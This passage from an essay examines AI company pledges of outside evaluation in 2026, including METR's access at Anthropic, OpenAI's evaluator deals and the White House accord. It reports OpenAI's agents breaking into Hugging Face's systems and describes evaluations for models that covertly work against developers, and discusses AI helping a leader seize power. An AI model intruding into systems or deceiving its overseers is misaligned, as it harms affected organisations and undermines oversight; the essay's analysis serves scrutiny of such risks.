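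Musk's offer to let his control shrink "quickly" also illustrates a general difficulty with such promises, which is that people make them while they are constrained but may have to keep them when they no longer are. On the character view, a sincere promise might well hold. On the change view, its sincerity would tell us little about how he would act when he later had to honour it. Sutskever and Brockman offered instead to give up shares and personal control and make themselves "easily firable", which would have let somebody else decide whether they stayed.

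### The promises of September 2026

Leaders of AI companies have recently asked publicly for constraints. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

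Anthropic has since carried out a good part of its pledge. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and that METR would publish its assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to those in public.

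Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both companies were seeking considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had become more open as they went on. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

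OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The company promised them "deep access", including to source code, training data and the researchers responsible for the work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The detailed terms are narrower than what Altman had pledged.

- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.
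- METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. Within that run it sets its own priorities.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented the terms as fulfilling the accord without mentioning that commitment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI can approve the teams' members and choose which staff they meet. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms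 it describes come largely from the assessors' own announcements.

HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of a National Public Radio story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety organisation. She complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

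These are real constraints, and the companies accepted them before any law required it. But accepting them is weak evidence of how the same people would behave with decisive AI. Public trust, government pressure and rivals' promises all gave the companies reasons to accept. OpenAI was also facing criticism because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, that July, and California had just sued it over that and other incidents. Decisive AI would remove this sort of outside pressure. Someone who wanted unchecked power later would also have good reason to sign.

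The other difficulty is that the evaluators are mostly looking for a different danger. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". A model that faithfully carried out a developer's bad intentions would pass. So would one that did whatever the chief executive wanted, unless the evaluators searched for that kind of loyalty. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies search for it and adopt a written rule, covering everyone including their own leaders, that the models will not help anyone seize power. METR's position at Anthropic comes closer to what is necessary, because METR may report on the company's practices as well as its models.

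Signatories of the accord met administration officials on 3 December to settle dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" for an independent board committee to meet by the same date. The controls are supposed to ensure that models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways". An intrusion ordered by the head of a company would not be unexpected to him, and the board committee would have to object.
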